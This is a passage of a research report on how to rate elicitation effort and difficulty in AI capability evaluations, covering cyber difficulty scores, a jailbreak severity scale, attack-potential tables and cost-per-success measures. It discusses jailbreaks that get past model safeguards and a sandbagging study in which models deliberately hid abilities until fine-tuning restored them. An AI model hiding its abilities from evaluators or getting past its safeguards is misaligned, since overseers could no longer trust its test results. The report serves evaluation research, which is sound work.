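| Exploit development | How complicated the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver |
| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the challenge needs, for example of cryptography |

Each of the four components is scored from 0 to 10, and a smooth maximum combines the scores, so the total is close to the highest one. Irregular suggests that a newcomer to security research can usually solve challenges scoring below 4, an experienced researcher those below 7, and an expert those below 9.

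Irregular wants to be able to say that a model consistently solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7. But the rater sets the level before any model attempts the challenge, so the level doesn't depend on how hard evaluators later try to get a model to solve it. A model that fails at level 7 after one attempt would get the same description as one that fails after a thousand. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capabilities without details of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about one test configuration.

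SOLVE has the same gap as attack potential when nobody has found a solution. If a challenge requires a new flaw that the rater doesn't know about, the rater can't judge how hard it is to find. The rater also can't score a known flaw by itself, because its difficulty depends on the solver's goal and whether the source code or a hint is available.

Unlike the Common Criteria's developers, Irregular has published a test of its scores. It scored 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge, and compared the scores with three other measures of difficulty. R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

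| Measure of difficulty | R² with SOLVE score |
|---|---|
| Label from the challenge's authors (beginner, easy, medium or hard) | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved it, on a log scale | 0.83 |
| Time until the first team solved it, on a log scale | 0.72 |

The number of teams and the first solve time were correlated (R² = 0.88), and Irregular doesn't expect any predictor to exceed that. On this evidence, SOLVE is about as good as the authors' own labels. Its advantages are that it shows where the difficulty lies and allows comparisons between challenges from different sources.

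These R² values come from only sixteen challenges. If the challenges were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.94 for the value of 0.83, and from about 0.37 to 0.90 for 0.72. Irregular instead chose challenges across a wide range of difficulty, which tends to raise R². The first solve time is also an imperfect measure, because teams decide when to start each challenge and some solutions take a lot of computing time. For the one challenge that no team solved, Irregular counted the full 48 hours of the competition as the solve time.

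A few challenges were clear outliers. Irregular attributes this partly to the scoring rules, which, for example, gave reverse-engineering challenges a zero for vulnerability discovery. It also warns that different experts may score the same challenge differently, but hasn't published a measurement of how much their scores vary. The smooth maximum also depends on how much harder each extra point makes a challenge, which a high R² doesn't show.

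### From single tasks to whole operations

According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026), leading AI companies have used SOLVE for about 18 months. SOLVE+ extends it to scenarios where a model must carry out an entire cyber operation. It scores six capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, intelligence gathering, operational security (avoiding detection), social engineering, and planning and orchestration.

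The six capabilities break down into 21 sub-capabilities, and raters have a written description of what each score means. For the scope of reconnaissance, for example, a 0 means the task gives the exact address to attack. A 5 can mean the task requires combining information from several environments to find a known target, and a 10 means the target is hardened and actively works against reconnaissance. Each capability's score is a weighted average of its sub-capability scores, and Irregular has a second person review the scores before it uses a new scenario. GlobalPlatform's draft levels for software could use similar written descriptions.

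The rater divides the scenario into steps and scores five of the capabilities, c₁ to c₅, at each step. The step's score is

s = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4).

This is a smooth maximum with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. Subtracting 4 ensures that a capability with a score of 0 adds nothing.

For example, if two capabilities score 3.0 and the other three score 0, the step scores ln(2e³ + 3 − 4), or 3.7. If the second capability scores 1.9 instead, the step scores 3.2.

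The same formula then combines the steps. Planning and orchestration has a single score, O, for the whole scenario, and the rater adds a fifth of it at the end. For m steps:

SOLVE+ = O/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₘ − (m − 1)).

Irregular's current best estimate, based on its data, is that planning can add at most two points. Two points multiply the difficulty of the whole scenario by e², or about seven.

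Irregular applied SOLVE+ to a published ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step, moving to a second computer with stolen passwords, scored 3.4, while the whole scenario scored 5.4. Planning scored 4.2, which added 0.84 points to the total, so the other nine steps added about 1.2. The complete operation called for an experienced researcher, even though every step was in the range a newcomer could manage.

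This avoids the problem O'Donoghue described in the smart-card table, where a long chain of flaws looks almost as easy as a single flaw. But the total depends on how the rater divides the work. Ten steps at 3.0 combine to 5.3, before planning is counted. If another rater merged them into five steps and still gave each one 3.0, they would combine to 4.6. Irregular recommends centring each step on one main capability, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. It also reports the score for every step, because two scenarios can reach the same total in very different ways.

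SOLVE+ measures difficulty for people. Irregular uses this to estimate what a model adds to its user's abilities, since a model that completes an expert-level step lets a novice do what otherwise only an expert could. For elicitation, difficulty for the model matters more. Irregular noted in 2025 that the two kinds of difficulty might differ significantly, and that it was unclear even in theory whether they were similar.

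### The severity of a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. When a model refuses to do something it can do, finding a jailbreak is part of elicitation. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026, the US government imposed export controls over a reported cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic had to suspend access. The company restored access around 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

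Companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious such a jailbreak was. Anthropic worked on a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a draft was published on 3 July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and a jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four axes.

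| Axis | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, beyond what existing tools can do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack with little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find |

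If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level. Anthropic can raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or is worse when combined with another, but can't lower it.

The last two axes take account of attacker skill and effort, and less effort earns a higher score. The two axes resemble the division in the smart-card rules, with discoverability roughly matching the effort of identification and ease of weaponization the effort of exploitation. The draft also separates two kinds of expertise. Skill with language models affects ease of weaponization, while cybersecurity skill affects capability gain, because a jailbreak is less useful if only an expert can tell which of the model's answers are correct. An elicitation rating might need the same separation, since a good prompt engineer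 and a good hacker could get stuck at different points.

Discoverability combines effort with secrecy, however. A jailbreak scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Suppose a researcher finds one in an afternoon and tells only Anthropic. Raters could reasonably disagree about its score. The secrecy suggests zero, but the short search suggests that somebody else could soon find it, and the draft gives the highest score to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public.

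The rating also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic describes a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. On such a scale, adding the axis scores is reasonable if the quantities they represent multiply, such as the damage from each attack and the number of people able to carry it out. The draft includes examples but no data on whether the axes should count equally or whether different raters would agree. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with two decades of experience with CVSS, whose users often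 score the same flaw differently.

Who does the rating also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) complained that developers grade jailbreaks in their own models, often with unpublished rubrics. One company might consider a jailbreak extremely serious while another considers it minor. Developers also have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise models that withstand outside testing. A rule against lowering the total score doesn't solve this if the company also chooses the component scores.

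Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale, but they want other developers to adopt it and extend it to other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons. They propose that developers publish their rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert, and that an outside organisation eventually take over the grading. Both have some stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests developers' models.

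Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a shared CVSS-style rating. The rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which seem similar to three of Anthropic's axes.

Other jailbreak scores leave out the effort needed to find the jailbreak. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, an organisation that pays bounties for jailbreaks, describes a score from 0 to 10. It gives 40% of the weight to how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, 30% to how well it adapts to different subjects, and 30% to how dangerous the resulting output is.

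### Attack potential as an average

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) comes closest to applying the Common Criteria table to AI. It adapts ISO/SAE 21434, the carmakers' standard, to rate attacks on people who use AI assistants. Five of its six factors match the Common Criteria's, and the sixth is how much the victim has to do. Higher scores mean an easier attack.

| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
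|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | GPU, server or software-defined radio | Cluster of GPUs | Restricted tools, such as advanced spyware |
| Expertise | Layman | Computing graduate | Expert with a doctorate-level knowledge of AI | Group of experts |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Frequent | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Public | Victim's email address | Victim's password | How the assistant works internally |
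| Preparation time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User interaction | None | Routine request | Unusual request | Extensive |

The average of the six scores gives the likelihood of an attack, from "very unlikely" (below 0.6) to "very likely" (2.4 or more). If a computing graduate can prepare an attack in a day on a laptop, at any time, with only the victim's email address and one routine request from the victim, the attack scores (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2)/6 = 2.5, which is "very likely".

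Averaging gives any single obstacle little effect on the rating. Suppose an attack requires secret details of how the assistant works but is otherwise as easy as possible. Its five scores of 3 and one of 0 average 2.5, so it is still rated "very likely". In the Common Criteria table, critical information alone adds 11 points and moves an otherwise effortless attack out of the lowest band. Equal weights also make the step from layman to graduate count as much as the step from a day to a week. The Common Criteria give 3 points for the first step and 1 for the second.

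The label "likelihood" is another departure. Like Common Criteria points, the scores leave out motivation, and an easy attack isn't likely if nobody wants to carry it out. The redefined levels are more useful because they show that evaluators can keep the familiar factors and describe them in terms that suit AI, such as a cluster of GPUs or knowledge of a model's internals.

### What developers promise about elicitation

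One assessment grades elicitation directly, but only as companies describe it in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. These frameworks are the companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks from their models.

The relevant criterion is whether a company justifies the claim that its elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors. The EU Code similarly requires developers to match the elicitation capabilities of misusers. The researchers could give a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%.

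| Company | Score for elicitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% |

OpenAI scored highest because it described several elicitation strategies in informed detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that tests should match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. The median score was 37.5%, about twice the frameworks' overall median of 18%.

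A company that went from no mention of elicitation to a perfect score on that criterion would raise its overall score by only 1.5 percentage points. The criterion makes up 30% of a group on monitoring capabilities, which is 40% of a larger group on monitoring, which is half of the section on risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 1.5%).

Stelling and colleagues looked at the frameworks, not at the reports companies publish about individual models. They say they assessed whether commitments exist, not how good the processes are or whether companies follow them. A company's score therefore doesn't show how long it actually tests a model. One researcher gave the first score for this criterion and two others reviewed it, which helps consistency but doesn't measure how closely independent raters would agree. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework.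 The scores are somewhat dated, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they cover.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) looks at companies' practices more broadly. It praises Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research and scheming for "strong elicitation", but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that this grade stands for "uneven validity or elicitation" and little external input. Such remarks are more informative about actual testing than a score for written commitments, but they don't show how much more elicitation the best company did than the others.

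### Effort in dollars

Dollar costs avoid many of these problems because they have a true zero and can be added together. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, puts the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that none was found below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, the figure describes an unsuccessful search, not the price of a working jailbreak.

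Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* makes the case for reporting expected cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts. A success rate of 1% sounds reassuring. But if each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to succeed after spending about $100, which many attackers can afford. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
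|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The second task has the higher success rate but costs over four times as much, partly because the evaluators allowed its runs more steps. A successful run ends when the model reaches its goal, but a failed run can continue to the limit, which was 1,000 steps for the second task and 100 for the other. If every success on the second task had come within the first $10 of a run, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the expected cost to about $240 or less. The $965 figure therefore depends on how the evaluators ran the model, and an attacker might find a cheaper way.

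Low success rates also make the figure imprecise. A rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 runs. If that were the whole test, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could range from about $190 to $38,000. Evaluators should report the number of runs along with the cost.

The measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose little by failing. Irregular doesn't recommend relying on it to assess a spy agency's attack on one well-guarded system, where a failed attempt could alert the defenders and close off the route. Because prices change quickly, a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well. A few developers already publish something similar. OpenAI's updated system card for GPT-5.2 gave average costs per success on Irregular's challenges, and Anthropic's for Claude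 Sonnet 4.5 gave average costs for attempts and successes on one cybersecurity test.

Irregular's advice on failures is more directly useful for rating elicitation effort. If a model never solves a task, Irregular says evaluators should report how much they spent before stopping, both on running the model and on giving it tools or human help. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one that evaluators abandoned after $2.

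With some assumptions, that spending can set a lower limit on the expected cost per success. Suppose evaluators make n independent runs at c dollars each, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. At 95% confidence, the expected cost per success, c/p, is therefore at least about nc/3, or a third of the total spent. The limit is about $3,300 after $10,000 of failed runs and about 67 cents after $2.

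This limit applies only to the setup the evaluators used. Irregular recommends adding a margin to cost estimates because attackers may have better agents or elicitation techniques, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

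## A trial effort rating for AI elicitation

No evaluator or standards body appears to grade elicitation effort with a points table. The trial rating below is this report's own illustration, and its point values are invented. Filling it in for real evaluations shows which facts such a table needs and how much the result depends on guesses.

A higher total should make a null result more reassuring, because the evaluators tried harder. It should also make a success less alarming, because someone misusing the model would need more effort to repeat it. For a null result, the points describe the evaluators' effort. A success needs a second score for the successful route that required the least effort, since evaluators often put in far more effort than that route requires.

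### Seven factors

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Up to 10 hours | Up to 40 hours | Up to 160 hours | Up to 640 hours |
| Compute per task, all runs | Up to $10 | Up to $40 | Up to $160 | Up to $640 |
| Elicitation skill | Casual user | Regular user | Specialist | Specialists in several methods |
| Subject skill | None | Trained | Expert | Experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the model | Public | Restricted | Sensitive | Critical |
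| Access | Public interface | Safeguards off, or similar special access | Fine-tuning | Weights |
| Agent software | Chat only | Ready-made agent | Agent adapted to the task | Agent built for the task |

Scores for labour and compute have no upper limit. Each further point means another quadrupling, so $2,000 of compute scores 4. The levels in the other five rows are only ranked. Adding their scores to those for labour and compute assumes that moving from regular user to specialist adds as much effort as quadrupling the hours, and nobody has tested that assumption.

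Expertise has two rows, one for each kind of skill in Anthropic's jailbreak scale. Only skill that evaluators apply to the elicitation earns points, so the skill of the experts who build a difficult test doesn't count.

The labels for knowledge come from the Common Criteria, which also let an evaluator choose an in-between value when a developer has altered a public design. An in-between value would suit a model that a company has fine-tuned from a public one.

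The table gives no separate points for the length of the test window because it already counts the hours and runs that a short window limits. Evaluators should still report the length, because a team with three days is unlikely to build and debug a new agent.

### Evidence that each factor matters

The evidence is strongest for compute, because one model in AISI's tests could complete much longer cyber tasks when it had more tokens. But the effect isn't universal. McFadyen and colleagues found that the performance of the models they ran on a medical benchmark levelled off within the models' usual budget.

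The value of labour is harder to isolate because extra hours often come with extra methods. In the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, the team did better in its second round, but permission to fine-tune probably helped more than the extra hours.

The evidence on elicitation skill is mostly indirect. The AI Security Institute says elicitation techniques can produce gains comparable to those from much more training compute, but a beginner could copy many of these techniques from a list. Skill matters when someone has to notice that an agent is failing for a trivial reason, or think of a prompt that isn't on the list. The institute's checklist covers finding and fixing egregious failures, but the institute describes norms for the more creative parts of the work as still developing.

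Such skill seems to have mattered in Anthropic's work on AES, where the model gave up until a researcher pushed it to continue. The benefit may be smaller on routine tasks. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI thinks its cyber tests may slightly underestimate open models, which were not tuned for the tests.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists user expertise among the factors that change a model's performance and describes two biology trials. In one, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did laboratory work, and mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of it. Both trials measured what a model adds to a person. To justify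 points for subject skill, researchers would need to give novices and experts the same model and compare what each group got out of it.

In the sandbagging study, fine-tuning restored hidden abilities more reliably than prompting did. Switching off safeguards adds little to a test unless the model would otherwise refuse to attempt it.

The points for knowledge and weights are based on argument. The password-locked models are an extreme case for knowledge, since anyone with the password could restore the hidden ability in one prompt. Few of a developer's secrets are likely to be that useful. Weights rank above fine-tuning because someone who has them can train the model in any way and alter its internal activity as it runs. A developer's fine-tuning service may restrict both.

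Agent software lets a model use tools and recover from mistakes. AISI's list of techniques includes having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. How much a given piece of agent software helps probably depends on the model, because the strongest models can now write some of this software themselves.

### The access that outside evaluators get

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that show how the levels of knowledge and access might look in practice. The arrangements are mainly for assessing risk and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), so they do not illustrate efforts at maximum elicitation.

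Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members get company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, with limited access to training, evaluations and internal deployment. If all six work full-time, that is 24 person-months, or about 3,800 hours, which scores 5 points for labour. It is eight times the three person-months that smart-card certifiers expect for testing a new chip.

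Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more exact terms. For six weeks, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). They can also read selected internal evaluations, transcripts from earlier runs and safety documents. OpenAI pays for the compute and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

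These terms would score 2 for knowledge but only 1 for access, since they include neither fine-tuning nor the weights. The score for knowledge is debatable, because under the Common Criteria definitions, information that a developer shares with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement is only "restricted", which scores 1. It seems better to score how closely the developer guards the information from everyone else, since information that only a few internal teams could see doesn't become easier for a misuser to get when a six-week outside assessment begins.

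Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-level" or "employee-like" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

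An evaluator stuck on a method that can't work would benefit more from such a conversation than from another month of testing. The trial rating records the conversation only as part of knowledge, where a label could easily hide it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and readers would learn more from that than from the label.

Some of what evaluators learn will stay secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe much of the missing evidence in general terms. Effort points should be easier to publish than evidence, because a competitor learns very little from "knowledge 2, access 1".

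### Two evaluations scored

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest cyber range to date, with no deliberately planted way in. It suits a trial rating because the same test produced both a success and a null result. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

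*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards off.

The other evaluation, the sandbagging study, has one column for each round. The second-round column includes the first round's work. An asterisk marks a guess.

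| Factor | Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sandbagging, first round | Sandbagging, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2* | 2* | 2 | 3 |
| Compute | 4 | 4* | 1* | 1* |
| Elicitation skill | 2* | 2* | 3* | 3* |
| Subject skill | 0* | 0* | 1* | 1* |
| Knowledge | 1* | 1* | 1 | 1 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent software | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1* |
| **Sum** | **11** | **11** | **10** | **12** |
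| **Smooth maximum** | **4.1** | **4.1** | **3.3** | **3.7** |

The labour score for Zero Energy assumes that two people worked full-time for the four days, or 64 hours in total. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000. The score for subject skill is 0 because the model worked without human help, although experts may have written its instructions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the guess is that AISI spent about as much as on the newer model.

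Calendar time would be a poor substitute for labour or compute here. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours each and the others at least 5.3, for a total of 124 hours or more. That exceeds the 96 hours in four days, so some of the runs must have overlapped.

In the sandbagging study, the hours (160, then another 80) and the permission to fine-tune are known, and the team gets a point for knowledge because it knew that some models might be hiding an ability. Its access is harder to score because, in the first round, it could examine the models' internal activity, which usually requires the weights, but couldn't fine-tune the models. The levels of access therefore don't follow a strict order, and a score of 1 understates what the team had.

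Under a sum, the two sandbagging rounds together rank first, with 12 points to Zero Energy's 11. The smooth maximum reverses that order. It treats each point as a quadrupling and ignores factors with no points, so Zero Energy's score is

log₄(4² + 4⁴ + 4² + 4¹ + 4¹ + 4¹) = log₄ 300 = 4.1.

Compute supplies 256 of the 300, so this rule mostly compares how much the evaluators spent on running models. The rule also isn't strictly valid here, because the formula for adding costs only works if every factor starts from the same cost, and 10 hours of a specialist's time costs far more than $10.

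An unsummed profile can't rank Zero Energy against either sandbagging column, because Zero Energy used more compute but the sandbagging team probably had a wider range of elicitation skills. The profile does rank the two rounds together above the first alone, since the team had more time and access and lost nothing, but readers hardly need a rating to see that.

The one-point difference between the sums is not meaningful. The sandbagging team examined five models, so its 240 hours come to 48 per model. Counting labour per model would remove a point and produce a tie. If each guess could be off by one point, GPT-6.2 Astra's total could be anywhere from 7 to 16, and the total for both sandbagging rounds from 8 to 15.

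Adding the points also hides the most useful fact in the table, which is that fine-tuning brought back a hidden ability and the 80 extra hours of labour might have achieved nothing without it. Access and labour each rise by one point between the two sandbagging columns, so the total gives both changes equal weight.

### A success and a null result on the same test

The two Zero Energy columns have the same scores, although one attempt succeeded and the other failed. This is correct because the rating measures effort spent, but a reader may also want to know how much work the success required. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, so the compute score for the cheapest known route is 2 instead of 4. That run was the best of 12, and someone planning an attack would do better to budget for the median cost of $168.

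Even these figures may be too low for a real network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. Smart-card evaluators would calculate the score twice, with and without the head start, as they do for open samples. AISI would need to repeat the test without the error to calculate both scores.

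GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is more informative than most null results because the same test worked on other models. The Astra runs show that the network is breakable and that a capable enough model can break it in AISI's setup. But they count as two positive controls rather than 23, because repeated runs of one model are weak evidence of how the procedure would work on another. Even two successes out of two guarantee only about 0.4 bits of evidence.

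Other tests make a faulty setup less likely. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, AISI's older and easier network. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on single challenges in network attack simulation. So the model can use the tools and carry out individual steps, at least against easier targets.

GPT-5.6 Sol may still have failed for a reason that better elicitation could fix. The Decoder points out that AISI's tests can't show whether a model lacks hacking ability or just can't keep a plan going through a long attack. An agent that kept better notes might help with planning but wouldn't supply missing hacking skills. AISI could learn more by testing the model with such an agent than by repeating the same runs.

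### Difficulty in bits

A bit scale avoids the invented points. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, under a fixed procedure. It needs 1/p attempts on average, so its difficulty above a single attempt is

b = log₂(1/p).

A success chance of 1 in 1,000 means about 1,000 expected attempts, which adds about 10 bits to the work of a single attempt. If each attempt uses 2.5 million tokens, or about 2^21.3, the expected total is 2.5 billion tokens, or about 2^31.2.

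GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. This puts its success probability per run, p, above 78% at 95% confidence, so breaking in takes at most 0.4 bits more effort than a single run. Its median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of 1.4 bits.

Null results give lower limits on the same difficulty scale. After n independent failures, p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, so the difficulty is at least log₂(n/3) bits. If GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from 12 runs (a guess), the difficulty is at least 2 bits. A thousand failures would raise the limit to 8.4 bits. Each doubling of the number of failures adds one bit, so a few extra runs add little.

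The scale works well for repeated sampling because the evaluator does the same thing each time and can count how often it succeeds. One condition is that somebody can recognise a success when it appears. This is usually easy in a hacking task, where the evaluator can check whether the model obtained the secret file. But if a model writes 1,000 laboratory protocols and one of them would work, a novice has no easy way to find it, and a rating of 10 bits, which counts only the sampling, leaves out most of the work.

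The other condition is that p describes a single task, not an average over many. A 10% success rate on ten tasks might mean that the model solves each task one time in ten, which is 3.3 bits per task, or that it always solves one task and never solves the other nine. With more attempts, the model would solve the remaining tasks in the first case but none of them in the second. Evaluators should therefore calculate bits for each task separately.

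### Why bits don't cover new methods

The bit count measures the difficulty of a known procedure. Suppose prompting brings out a hidden ability once in a million attempts, which is 20 bits. An evaluator then fine-tunes the model on one correct answer, and the ability appears nearly every time. The difficulty is now almost 0 bits plus the effort of a short training run, and the evaluator could not have predicted this drop by trying more prompts. SIKE's rating collapsed similarly when two mathematicians found a new attack.

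An attempt at inventing a method is also hard to define. People learn from failures, read each other's work and sometimes all overlook the same thing, so their ideas aren't random draws with a fixed chance of success.

If the search has already succeeded, evaluators can at least record its cost separately. Let F be the cost of finding the method, c the cost of an attempt and N the number of successes anyone wants from it. The average cost per success is

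F/N + c/p.

With F at $100,000 and c/p at $10, a single success costs $100,010, while a thousand successes cost $110 each. The base-2 logarithm of the average cost in dollars falls from 16.6 to 6.8 bits, so a rating that doesn't state N could be wrong by almost ten bits. F and c/p correspond to identification and exploitation in smart-card ratings.

F is unknown when the result is null. An evaluator can report spending $100,000 looking for a better method, but that doesn't set a lower limit on what the search would cost someone with a better idea. The lower limit of log₂(n/3) bits applies only to repetitions of the same procedure.

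### Levels tied to a reference procedure

NIST defined its post-quantum security categories by reference problems, partly because it couldn't predict the cost of future attacks. Evaluators could define levels of elicitation by reference procedures for the same reason. A rough sketch might have four:

| Level | Reference procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Five attempts per task at up to 2.5 million tokens each, with a ready-made agent |
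| 2 | Safeguards off, prompts tuned on separate practice tasks, and a token budget that rises until success levels off |
| 3 | Level 2, plus fine-tuning and 160 hours of work by specialists in elicitation and the subject |
| 4 | Level 3, plus the weights, internal documents and four months for a team of six |

The Level 1 budget is the one the AI Security Institute used to compare open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks. The 160 hours correspond to the EU Code's 20 business days for one person, and the Level 4 team is the same size as Apollo Research's team at OpenAI.

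An evaluation could qualify for a level if the evaluators did everything in the reference procedure. It could also qualify if they ran their own method and the reference procedure on the same positive controls and showed that theirs recovered at least as many hidden abilities. A quick new technique could then reach Level 3 without 160 hours of work.

Under the first rule, the first sandbagging round falls short of Level 3 despite its 160 hours, because the team couldn't fine-tune. Zero Energy comes closest to Level 2. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol would be reported as "not found at Level 2", so readers would know that nobody had claimed to rule out success with fine-tuning.

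Shared levels might also help explain results that seem to conflict. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI found that the same model broke into Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, in every completed run. Irregular's targets may have been better defended, AISI may have elicited more of the model's ability, or the setup error may have caused the difference. If both had worked at the same level, the targets would more likely explain the difference.

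Raters would still disagree about whether an evaluator's work met each requirement. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) reduces this problem by using only yes-or-no questions. It rates the effort of using AI in each of four stages of an attack. A stage scores 0 if a suitable AI tool already exists. If not, it scores 1 if data for training one exists, 2 if the attacker can generate such data automatically, and 3 otherwise. Mehra and colleagues leave out whether a tool needs expertise because people define expertise differently.

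Elicitation levels could be based on similar questions, such as whether the evaluators fine-tuned the model or whether the success rate was still rising when they stopped. The answers would be easier to check than a judgment that a team was "expert".

Mehra and colleagues' rule for the overall score suits elicitation less well. They take the lowest of the four stage scores, reasoning that one stage open to AI exposes the whole flaw. A minimum gives the effort required when an attacker can choose between alternative routes. But an attacker normally has to complete every stage, so one easy stage doesn't make the whole attack easy. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that their design choices still need empirical validation.

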